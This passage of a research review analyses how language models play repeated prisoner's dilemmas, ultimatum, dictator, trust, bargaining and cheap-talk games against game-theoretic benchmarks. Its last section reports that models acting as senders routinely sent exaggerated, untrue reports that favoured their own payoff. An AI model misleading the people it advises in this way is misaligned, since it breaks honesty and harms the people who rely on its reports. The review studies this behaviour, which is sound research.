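Pal and colleagues then told the models the chance that the game would end after each round, setting the probability of another round, δ, at 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. As δ fell, the number of answers in which Gemini cooperated in the first round dropped from 49 out of 50 to 45, 30 and 10. GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round almost every time, but the number of answers in which it resumed cooperation after defecting against a cooperating partner fell from 43 to 9. Claude gave exactly the same answers at all four values, and Llama followed the grim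 trigger strategy in all but two of its 1,000 answers.

Two copies of Claude would cooperate in every round at any δ. Two self-interested players using grim trigger would do the same whenever δ is at least 0.5, so the cooperation rates would be identical. But an equilibrium depends on the whole plan, including what each player would do after a defection that never happens, and Claude's plan fails this test. Against Forgiver, a constant defector earns 5 in the first round, 1 in the second while Forgiver retaliates, 5 in the third because Forgiver cooperates again after mutual defection, and so on:

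5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + … = (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²).

Cooperating with Forgiver earns 3/(1 − δ), and defecting earns 2/(1 + δ) more. This difference is positive for every δ, so a self-interested player facing Forgiver should defect. Two Forgivers are therefore not in equilibrium unless the game goes on forever, in which case both plans average 3 points a round.

The size of this failure depends on the horizon. At δ = 0.99 a constant defector expects 301 points and a cooperator 300, so Claude's plan departs from equilibrium, but this matters little in practice. At δ = 0.5 the defector expects 7.3 points, 22% more than the cooperator's 6.

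Llama's case is different, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at all four values of δ that Pal and colleagues tested and stops being one only below 0.5. A model that gives the same answer at 0.99 and 0.5 may well give it at 0.1 too, where no equilibrium has both players cooperating throughout. The prospect of future rounds makes cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player, so if a model would cooperate without that prospect, its cooperation must have some other cause. Its play may match an equilibrium at some values of δ only by coincidence.

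Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the direction that theory predicts, although Pal and colleagues found that the models' plans were not equilibria at any of the four values. To judge whether cooperation is strategic, I would give more weight to this kind of adjustment than to the exact equilibrium test, which people's strategies often fail too.

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, experienced people adjust to δ far more than most of these models do. Models that ignore δ are closer to inexperienced people in this respect, but they cooperate much more. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes similar insensitivity in a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, where two GPT-3.5 players cooperated at high rates that barely changed with δ or the reward for cooperating. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata's group found that GPT-4 instead defected in every round once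 the prompt gave any chance of the game ending, however small.

Tournaments run by King's College London and the University of Oxford in 2025 went below the 0.5 threshold. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven tournaments with more than 30,000 decisions, in which small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The prompt gave the models the full history, the payoffs and the chance that the game would end. According to Pal and colleagues, the payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players with higher average scores had more copies in the next tournament round.

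In the harshest tournament, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so the continuation probability δ was 0.25, too low to sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its decisions, close to what theory predicts for a self-interested player. OpenAI's model clearly departed from equilibrium, cooperating almost every time even though the prompt stated these odds, and the selection process eliminated it.

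After cooperating with an opponent who defected, Gemini cooperated again about 3% of the time, OpenAI's model 16% to 47%, and Claude 3 Haiku about 63%. The researchers take these differences and the models' written explanations as evidence of genuine strategic reasoning. Gemini mentioned the short horizon in 98.6% of its explanations in the harshest tournament. Gemini's change in play is better evidence than the explanations, because a model can write a plausible reason for a choice that had another cause.

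Tournament scores are less informative about equilibrium, because a score depends on who else is playing. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against 240 classic strategies and found that they scored about as well as the best of them. When Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments among the five strategies they had inferred, Claude's won 12, even though a player that always defects could have exploited it.

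### Changing the payoffs and the instructions

Pal and colleagues also varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points and mutual defection earned each x, while a lone defector got 10 + x and a lone cooperator got 0. Grim trigger supports cooperation in this game when δ is at least x/10. The prompt again described the game's length only as several rounds, so cooperation was compatible with equilibrium when x was small, but when x was near 10 it was compatible only under the assumption of a very long game.

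As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 46 of 50 answers to 5. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation, but its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 answers to 24. Claude's answers did not change.

When x = 10, mutual cooperation pays the same as mutual defection, and cooperating only moves 10 points from one player to the other. A self-interested player has no reason to do this in a game that might end, and neither does a player who cares about the joint total, which is always 20. Yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, while Gemini did so in 14 and GPT-5 in 8. Aversion to inequality could explain this if the models expected their partners to cooperate, since defecting would then leave the players 20 points apart. A habit of opening with L could also explain it, since L always stood for cooperation and always came first in the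 prompt.

Other versions of the prompt added one sentence of instruction. With "Maximize your own number of points", first-round cooperation fell to zero for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, although the original prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in all 50 first rounds. When asked to think about fair outcomes, all five models opened with cooperation every time. The three models that switched to defection were evidently able to plan it, so simple inability does not explain their usual cooperation. It is less clear that they calculated anything, because constant defection is often a poor way to collect points over several rounds.

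### A known last round

In a further experiment, the five models played actual ten-round games in all 15 pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. This is compatible with equilibrium, since they were not told which round would be last.

When the prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five models still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games. As Pal and colleagues point out, a self-interested player would defect in round ten whatever it believed about its partner, so the other four models departed from this prediction. Against a cooperator, they scored 2 points less in that round than they would have by defecting, and against GPT-5 they scored 1 point less.

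Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applied backward induction. GPT-5's play fits that description but does not show that it is unable to do so, because its plan earns the most against a partner that cooperates until someone defects. The plan also resembles how the participants studied by Embrey and colleagues played after practice. The other four models cooperated in the last round far more than even first-time human players do.

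The contrast may partly reflect how much each model could reason before answering, because GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, while the prompt asked every model for a single letter and no explanation. Five models are also too few to tell whether last-round defection varies by developer or by model generation. Affonso's survey of 25 models can address that question better.

### Games between people and GPT-5.2

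When a model plays against people, the people have their own money at stake. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI chatbot. In each round, a player earned 37 points for defecting alone, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the probability of another round (δ) is at least 0.35, so two self-interested players could sustain it at 0.8.

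| Partner and conversation | Participants' cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, none** | 49% |
| **GPT-5.2, before the first round** | 84% |
| **GPT-5.2, before every round** | 85% |
| **Another person, before every round** | about 77% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games in every condition, and in nearly all games without conversation. Without conversation, its partner defected first in 99.6% of games where cooperation broke down. Its play mostly fits tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos report that it punished defection for longer than people did, an average of 2.4 rounds without conversation, and connect this with GPT-4's unforgiving play. Part of the difference may come from its partners, because tit-for-tat keeps defecting as long as the other player does.

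This way of playing was also profitable. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of participants in the condition without conversation planned to always defect. If the other 60% would cooperate until someone defected, tit-for-tat earns an expected 117 points or so on average (150 against a cooperative partner and 68 against a constant defector), while constant defection earns 97 (105 and 85). A self-interested player with accurate beliefs about these participants would also have opened with cooperation, so GPT-5.2's cooperation here is not evidence of generosity. Participants who always defected could expect 105 points a game against tit-for-tat, when cooperating would have earned them 150.

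Conversation removed almost all of the constant defection, even when it was limited to a single exchange before the first round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that GPT-5.2 was so predictable that there was little need for further conversation to repair cooperation. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, contrary to earlier findings that people cooperate less with machines. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs of people played at a different university and had 40 seconds to talk instead of 120. The experiment also had no condition in which people played each other without conversation, so it can't show whether the 49% is low because the partner was a machine.

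### Longer visible histories

Although grim trigger and tit-for-tat require players to remember past moves, language models cooperated less when shown longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Seven open-weight models each played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt stated a 99% chance of another round. The researchers showed the models between 0 and 80 past rounds and asked them to reason before choosing.

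The prisoner's dilemma was the game least affected by how many past rounds the models could see. Five of the seven models cooperated in essentially every round at every history length from one round up. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 96.9% with two visible rounds to 85.3% with 80. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, and was already down to 36.2% with five visible rounds. The declines were broader in the other games. In a public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B went from 75.4% to 4.0%, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

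At δ = 0.99, constant cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria, so neither the five models' full cooperation nor GPT-OSS-20B's low rate is in itself a departure from theory, though a pair that settles into defection is in the worse equilibrium. Without visible history, neither copy can respond to what the other did, so cooperating can't raise later payoffs and a self-interested player should always defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates without history were 2.7% for Gemma-3-12B, 81.7% for Mistral-7B and between 36% and 54% for the rest. The rates between 36% and 54% could be largely random error, but Mistral-7B's is too high for random error alone.

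Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection sets off retaliation, and that the record of both, which stays in the prompt, makes further defection more likely. They tested this in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds visible but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, so the content of the history, and not just its length, had reduced cooperation.

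They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. The trained model cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, but 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

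A long history can also make a model more cooperative. According to Pal and colleagues' summary of the study by Fontana and colleagues, Llama 2 played against an opponent that always defected, with the whole game visible, and began cooperating unconditionally after round 50. By then the evidence against cooperating was strongest, so this looks like a failure to use the history rather than a generous response to it.

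### Similar partners and copies

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of language models with more similar internal activity did better in four games that the researchers class as cooperative. They tested 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. To measure similarity, they fed the same texts to every model and compared the resulting patterns of internal activity. The result held after they allowed for differences in model size and performance.

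None of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma. The closest was a five-round public goods game in which the pot grew by 30%, so each dollar contributed returned only 65 cents to the contributor. If the players know that there are five rounds, game theory predicts that self-interested players will contribute nothing, and contributions by similar pairs would depart from that prediction. In the other games, players mostly do well by anticipating their partner. In one, a player gives a one-word hint and the partner guesses the secret word, and the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. This is good evidence that similar models understand each other better, but only the public goods result bears on whether they will give up some of their own payoff to help each other.

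Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, address more directly why a model might treat a copy differently. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Cooperation therefore depended on the expected link between the two choices, not on the partner's identity. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating for this reason, while the standard equilibrium calculation treats the other player's choice as independent. This reasoning is unlikely to explain the cooperation that Akata and Pal observed in self-play, because their prompts described the partner only as another player or another agent.

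## Play in ultimatum, dictator, trust and bargaining games

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may raise the proposer's own payoff by avoiding a refusal, whereas cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma always lowers the player's own payoff. A self-interested proposer's best offer depends on what responders are likely to accept.

### What a generous offer can show

People often reject offers below 20% of the total, according to the review of earlier experiments by Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. The acceptance rates in this table are invented, but they follow the same pattern:

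| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| **40%** | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| **50%** | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Of these three offers, 40% earns the most. Human proposers also offer roughly 40% on average, so a model that makes this offer may be favouring fairness, copying people or maximising its expected payoff.

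Offers above 50% are harder to explain by self-interest. If responders always accept half, offering more only gives money away. Inequity aversion doesn't explain such offers either, since players in Fehr and Schmidt's model dislike getting less than the other player at least as much as they dislike getting more. A proposer who offers 70% might value the other player's payoff above its own, greatly overestimate the risk of refusal, or have confused the two shares.

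Dictator gifts are clearer evidence of a player's preferences than ultimatum offers are, but the two can also be compared. A player should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as it gives as a dictator. Suppose its preferred split as a dictator gives the other side 30%. If it offered only 20% in the ultimatum game, it would be proposing a split that it likes less and that responders are no more likely to accept. This reasoning applies to selfish, fair-minded and altruistic players, provided they think a larger offer is at least as likely to be accepted as a smaller one. A player that consistently offers less in the ultimatum game than it gives as a dictator either has no stable preferences over the outcomes or is responding to something other than the rules.

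### Six models dividing $10 to $10,000

In the experiments by Araujo and Uhlig, average ultimatum offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. The middle three columns of the table give the estimated effect, in percentage points, of changing one feature of the prompt on the offer. The last column gives the average of each model's stated minimum acceptable share as a responder.

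| | Average offer | Stake ten times larger | Human responder instead of AI | Advising a person instead of playing for itself | Minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 7.5% | 0 | +7 | −10 | 0.2% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 23.2% | +6 | −24 | −1 | 11.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1 32B** | 33.1% | −5 | +27 | −13 | 16.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44.1% | −6 | −2 | −72 | 10.0% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 62.3% | −6 | +7 | +1 | 46.7% |
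| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 67.9% | −16 | +13 | −5 | 36.3% |

The subgame-perfect prediction is the same at every stake. Four of the six models moved towards it as the stakes rose, GPT-5 mini stayed close throughout, and Gemma moved away.

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% is similar to what people offer, but it combines two very different kinds of answer. At a stake of $10, with another AI as the responder, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. This may be because training has taught it to look after the user. Since the model earns no money, it can be generous with its own share and careful with the user's. If so, the model has a stable disposition towards the user rather than towards other players. However, the advice prompt also described the task as "an economic problem", which may have triggered a textbook answer. Advising a person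 lowered the offers of three other models much less and made no clear difference to Gemma or Mistral.

As responders, the models stated the minimum they would accept rather than responding to actual offers. A high minimum departs from self-interest, and the risk of refusal can't explain it. Mistral set a minimum of about half, though its answers varied a lot. Llama 3.2 3B also required at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, where its minimum was very low. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer. On average, every model offered more than its own minimum, so a model that expected its opponent to behave as it does could have kept more.

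Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much money the proposers gave up. They assume that people accept any offer of at least 25% and that an AI responder accepts anything above the minimum the proposing model itself would accept on average. When playing for itself, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 96% of what it could have earned, whether the responder was a person or an AI. GPT-5 mini lost 8% against an AI and 60% against a person.

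Some of these losses come from offering too little, because an offer below the assumed minimum counts as a total loss. Llama lost money by offering too much. GPT-5 mini offered people about 18% on average, and for its loss to reach 60%, about half of its offers must have been below 25%. When it advised a person facing an AI, its estimated loss was 96%, although both its average offer and its average minimum as a responder were around 1%. Most of those offers evidently missed the minimum by a tiny amount. The claim that all six models leave money on the table is therefore correct under these assumptions, but it covers both offers that were too high and offers that were too low.

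Araujo and Uhlig suggest that preference training caused the very generous offers by rewarding politeness too strongly. They didn't test this by comparing a model before and after that training. GPT-5 mini presumably had such training too but offers very little, so preference training doesn't always produce generosity.

The models' written explanations suggest that large offers may come from weak strategic reasoning instead of altruism. In many of them, the model treats refusal as the main danger and recommends a large offer to avoid it. In one, Mistral advises giving away $9 of $10 to make a non-zero payoff as likely as possible. A proposer that reasons this way is still trying to earn money but offers far more than it needs to avoid refusal. Other explanations refer to tit-for-tat, although the game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a stated rationale may not be what produced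 the offer.

### Ultimatum offers compared with dictator gifts

Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both games, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They prompted each model 150 times for every combination of game, stake and starting wealth. They compared the results with a 2011 experiment in north-east India by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which the largest stake, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

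The human proposers in that experiment offered only 19% on average, less than half the usual figure, and their offers fell from 24% at the smallest stake to 12% at the largest. Andersen's instructions deliberately encouraged low offers by explaining that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The models got the same explanation after an opening line telling them to respond as if they were human.

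The table averages the results over the four stakes that the human participants also faced.

| | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 45% | 31% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 38% | 24% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 28% | 14% |
| **Opus 4.1** | 20% | 4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 4% | 0% |
| **Sonnet 4.5** | 37% | 39% |
| **GPT-4o** | 34% | 46% |
| **GPT-4** | 23% | 49% |
| **Kimi K1.5** | 6% | 37% |
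| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 2% | 8% |
| **People** | 19% | not tested |

(The study's appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models it calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so those labels may be wrong.)

Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as a player who considers the risk of refusal would. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the ten that wrote out its reasoning before answering, gave almost nothing as a dictator. GPT-5.1 gave away 31% when nobody could refuse, so the risk of refusal explains at most part of its 45% ultimatum offer.

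Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game. The evidence is strong for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, which gave far more as dictators, when the other player couldn't refuse, than they offered in the ultimatum game. No stable preference over outcomes fits that pattern. The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4.5, whose averages in the two games were nearly equal. When the stake was 2,000 rupees, it offered 40% in the ultimatum game and gave 20% as a dictator.

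The prompts may also have contributed, because the argument for a minimal offer is much longer in the ultimatum version, which could have lowered the offers of a model that tends to follow suggestions. When the end of the ultimatum prompt included a second request to respond as a human, the estimated offer rose by 30 percentage points for Kimi, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, and fell by 7 for Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine of the ten, by about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi. Starting wealth made no significant difference to people's offers. If this wealth counted toward the gap between a model and the responder, aversion to inequality should have raised the model's offer.

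The comparison with people depends heavily on Andersen's unusual instructions. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, more than twice the 19% that people offered under those instructions, but 45% would be ordinary in most ultimatum experiments. The research question determines whether the model should be compared with people who read the same instructions or with people in general.

### Trust games

Like an ultimatum offer, sending money in a trust game doesn't show that a player is unselfish, because a selfish sender will also send money if it expects enough back. When the experimenter triples the amount sent, the sender profits if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. In a one-shot game, the amount the receiver returns is better evidence of unselfishness, because a selfish receiver would return nothing.

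In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (the forerunner of Gemini) with 82 women who had played similar games in a laboratory. They ran the models between November 2023 and January 2024, so their results describe early chatbots. In the trust game, both players started with 12 points, and the receiver could return points from its own 12 as well as from the tripled transfer.

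| | One-shot: sent | One-shot: returned | Six rounds, first round: sent | Six rounds, first round: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | about 50% | 17% | over 60% | 34% |
| **ChatGPT-4** | about 50% | 32% | about 50% | 51% |
| **Claude and Bard** | about 50% | 23% to 27% | over 60% (Claude), about 50% (Bard) | 17% to 21% |

In the one-shot game, the models sent about as much as people did but returned more. Returns are measured as shares of everything the receiver held, so the human figure is well below the usual 37%. A sender who sent 4 points needed 17% of the receiver's total back to break even, and one who sent all 12 needed 25%. The women's average return was therefore enough for the sender to break even only on the smallest transfer, while the models' returns were enough for most or all transfers.

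People sent and returned much more when they knew they would play six rounds with the same partner. Claude sent more but returned less, and Bard did not send more. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard hardly reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less.

The method may explain some of this. Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot to play both roles, and they requested thirty one-shot games or five repeated ones at a time. A chatbot that writes out thirty games in one reply may be making up a plausible set of results instead of deciding each game separately. The replies also followed instructions closely. One-shot returns were between 0% and 17% when the prompt asked for a selfish player and between 37% and 50% when it asked for an unselfish one. These instructions changed play at least twice as much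 as the choice of model did.

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured how much 20 models expect the receiver in a trust game to return. They gave each model five invented exchanges and asked what share the receiver would return next. They used each answer to generate five new exchanges and repeated this up to 30 times, until the answers reflected the model's own expectations rather than the starting examples. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human average return of 37%. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns.

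A self-interested sender with GPT-4.1's expectations would send money, so social preferences aren't needed to explain why such a model sends. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the receiver, and its expectations predicted the amounts it returned slightly better than the human distribution did. This suggests that GPT-4.1 plays as it expects others to play, which is at least as consistent with imitation as with concern for the sender.

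*Social Priors* (2026) compares prosocial and antisocial versions of the same models. The prosocial versions sent more money to unfamiliar people and expected more back, so the difference in trust could come from expectations as well as generosity. The prosocial versions also responded erratically to evidence about a partner. After seeing the partner exploit others in three exchanges, both versions sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial versions still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30. Neither self-interest nor a preference for reciprocity explains why they would send more as the evidence against the partner grew.

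### Negotiating over prices and contracts

In most real bargaining, both sides talk and make offers but keep their limits private. The buyer's limit is the most they would pay, and the seller's is the least they would accept. The difference is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. A good negotiator has to claim a reasonable share, reach a deal when one is possible and walk away when none is. Talking also lets negotiators lie about their limits, which the next section covers.

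In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame-perfect equilibrium to games with private information. In this equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one given its beliefs, and each player updates those beliefs correctly from what the other side does.

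The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus, ignoring losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Under the main prompts, which specified that delay reduces the surplus, this delay used up 21% to 34% of it.

| | Weakest models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of surplus captured, ignoring delay** | 91.0% | 98.9% |
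| **Average rounds** | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| **Negotiations in which one side accepted a loss** | 19.2% | 0.0% |

The prompts gave the models the profit formulas, and refusing to trade is better than accepting a loss-making contract. The stronger models avoided these losses, so weak calculation probably explains most of them. However, the flagship models were further from the equilibrium number of rounds than the weakest models.

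How the models divided the surplus depended more on the developer. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Because both sides were the same model, Qwen's figure shows that it concedes more as a seller than as a buyer, not that it is generous or greedy in general. Against flagship models from the other two companies, Qwen's flagship kept only 27% as a seller, the worst result of any. Liang and Xu found that the stated cost of waiting explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design could account for. In bargaining theory, the division also depends on patience, so the models were responding to a strategically relevant factor.

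Several studies find that models concede too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people in the same game, but they did so by making conciliatory offers designed to win acceptance. Human players made tougher proposals and were refused more often, according to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026). Statistical agents built for the game earned more than either. Players with similar earnings can therefore play differently, and an agent that concedes readily may do much worse against an opponent that exploits this.

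*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, with 15,000 negotiations in which five frontier models played each other as both buyer and seller. The most successful model opened with an extreme price and then conceded enough to close, which earned it the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. A buyer that starts low and raises its offer gradually can pay less when the seller's costs are low and still reach a deal when they are higher. A buyer that concedes quickly loses this advantage.

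Conceding quickly brought neither more money nor more deals, so it was a poor strategy even for a negotiator who mainly wanted a deal. An earlier study of consumer markets, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), did find a trade-off between a seller's deal rate and its profit margin. OpenAI's o3 negotiated best overall in that study.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models to negotiate. Supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reward training against a fixed opponent then led to more deals but reversed some of the gains in surplus share. They attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. Reward training can therefore make a model more accommodating even when it doesn't reward concern for the other side.

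In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models bargained over several issues at once, and those that received information about their partner's priorities didn't reliably get better deals. They represented these priorities accurately in their reasoning but often conceded on what their partner valued without getting enough in return. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. GPT-4 had a similar problem using what it knew in the Battle of the Sexes, where it failed to act on its own predictions.

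In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison, and in two of them it randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

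The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results. The experiment has no equilibrium benchmark, and Anthropic recruited the volunteers from its own staff, but it shows stronger models gaining more when they bargain with weaker ones from the same developer. Liang and Xu found this within OpenAI's family too, but Qwen's poor results as a seller show that the advantage doesn't always hold against opponents from other companies.

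Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but this made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic controlled for those sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, the patience stated in the prompt affected the division more than anything else they varied. An agent may respond more to a number that changes the payoffs than to a request to be tough.

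## Honesty in message games and conduct in simulated markets

A negotiator can gain by lying about its limit, but the final price also depends on patience, opening offers and skill. Economists therefore study lying in a simpler setting, the sender-receiver game, in which one player has information that the other needs to make a decision. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a version with a coin toss. The sender sees the coin and reports heads or tails, truthfully or not. The receiver sees only the report and guesses how the coin landed. The receiver wins if the guess is correct, and otherwise the sender wins.

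### What theory predicts when talk is free

Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them costs nothing and binds nobody. In the coin game they should carry no information. If the receiver usually believed the sender, the sender would do best by always lying. The receiver would then do best by never believing it, and the sender would switch to telling the truth. In equilibrium the sender lies half the time and the receiver believes it half the time. The predicted truth-telling rate for self-interested players is therefore 50%, not 0%, because a receiver can exploit constant lying as easily as constant honesty.

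An adviser's interests usually conflict only partly with those of the person advised. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this case in 1982. The sender sees a number ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action and wants it as close as possible to ω, while the sender wants it as close as possible to ω + b. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and that player's target. A salesperson on commission is in a similar position to the sender, wanting the customer to buy slightly more than they need.

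The sender can't credibly state the exact number, because if the receiver believed it, the sender would gain by adding b to it. But the sender can credibly say which of a few ranges the number falls in. When b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63, the midpoints. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer "low" and senders with higher numbers prefer "high", so nobody gains by lying. A smaller b allows more ranges, up to seven when b = 0.01. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

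*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier laboratory experiments in which people revealed more than game theory predicts and receivers sometimes trusted biased messages too much. Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment found that people lie more when they gain more from it and less when the lie costs the other person more. In another common test, participants roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. A self-interested participant would report a six every time. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled many such experiments in 2019 and found that people give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying.

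Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out any dislike of lying. *Truth and Deception* (2026) shows that adding even a tiny dislike can restore full communication. Truthful messages are therefore evidence of some preference for honesty, but not of how much a player would sacrifice for it.

### Messages that are informative but untrue

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave each model the number, the value of b and the payoff rule. The researchers used a statistical receiver, rather than a person or language model, that learned from each model's messages what number they usually indicated. The table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which too often failed to follow the required format.

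| b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| **Most informative equilibrium** | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The models revealed less information as the conflict grew, but always far more than the equilibrium prediction. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

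Yet most of these messages were false. The models typically reported ω + b, the sender's ideal action. When b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that figure. A self-interested sender would report this number if it expected the receiver to take it at face value. The exaggeration failed only because the statistical receiver learned to subtract b. I would therefore not count the high scores as evidence of honesty. They fit a sender that considers its own interest but not how a wary receiver would respond.

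Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and b. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%. The researchers conclude that the reasoning models have the strategic ability but don't use it unless asked.

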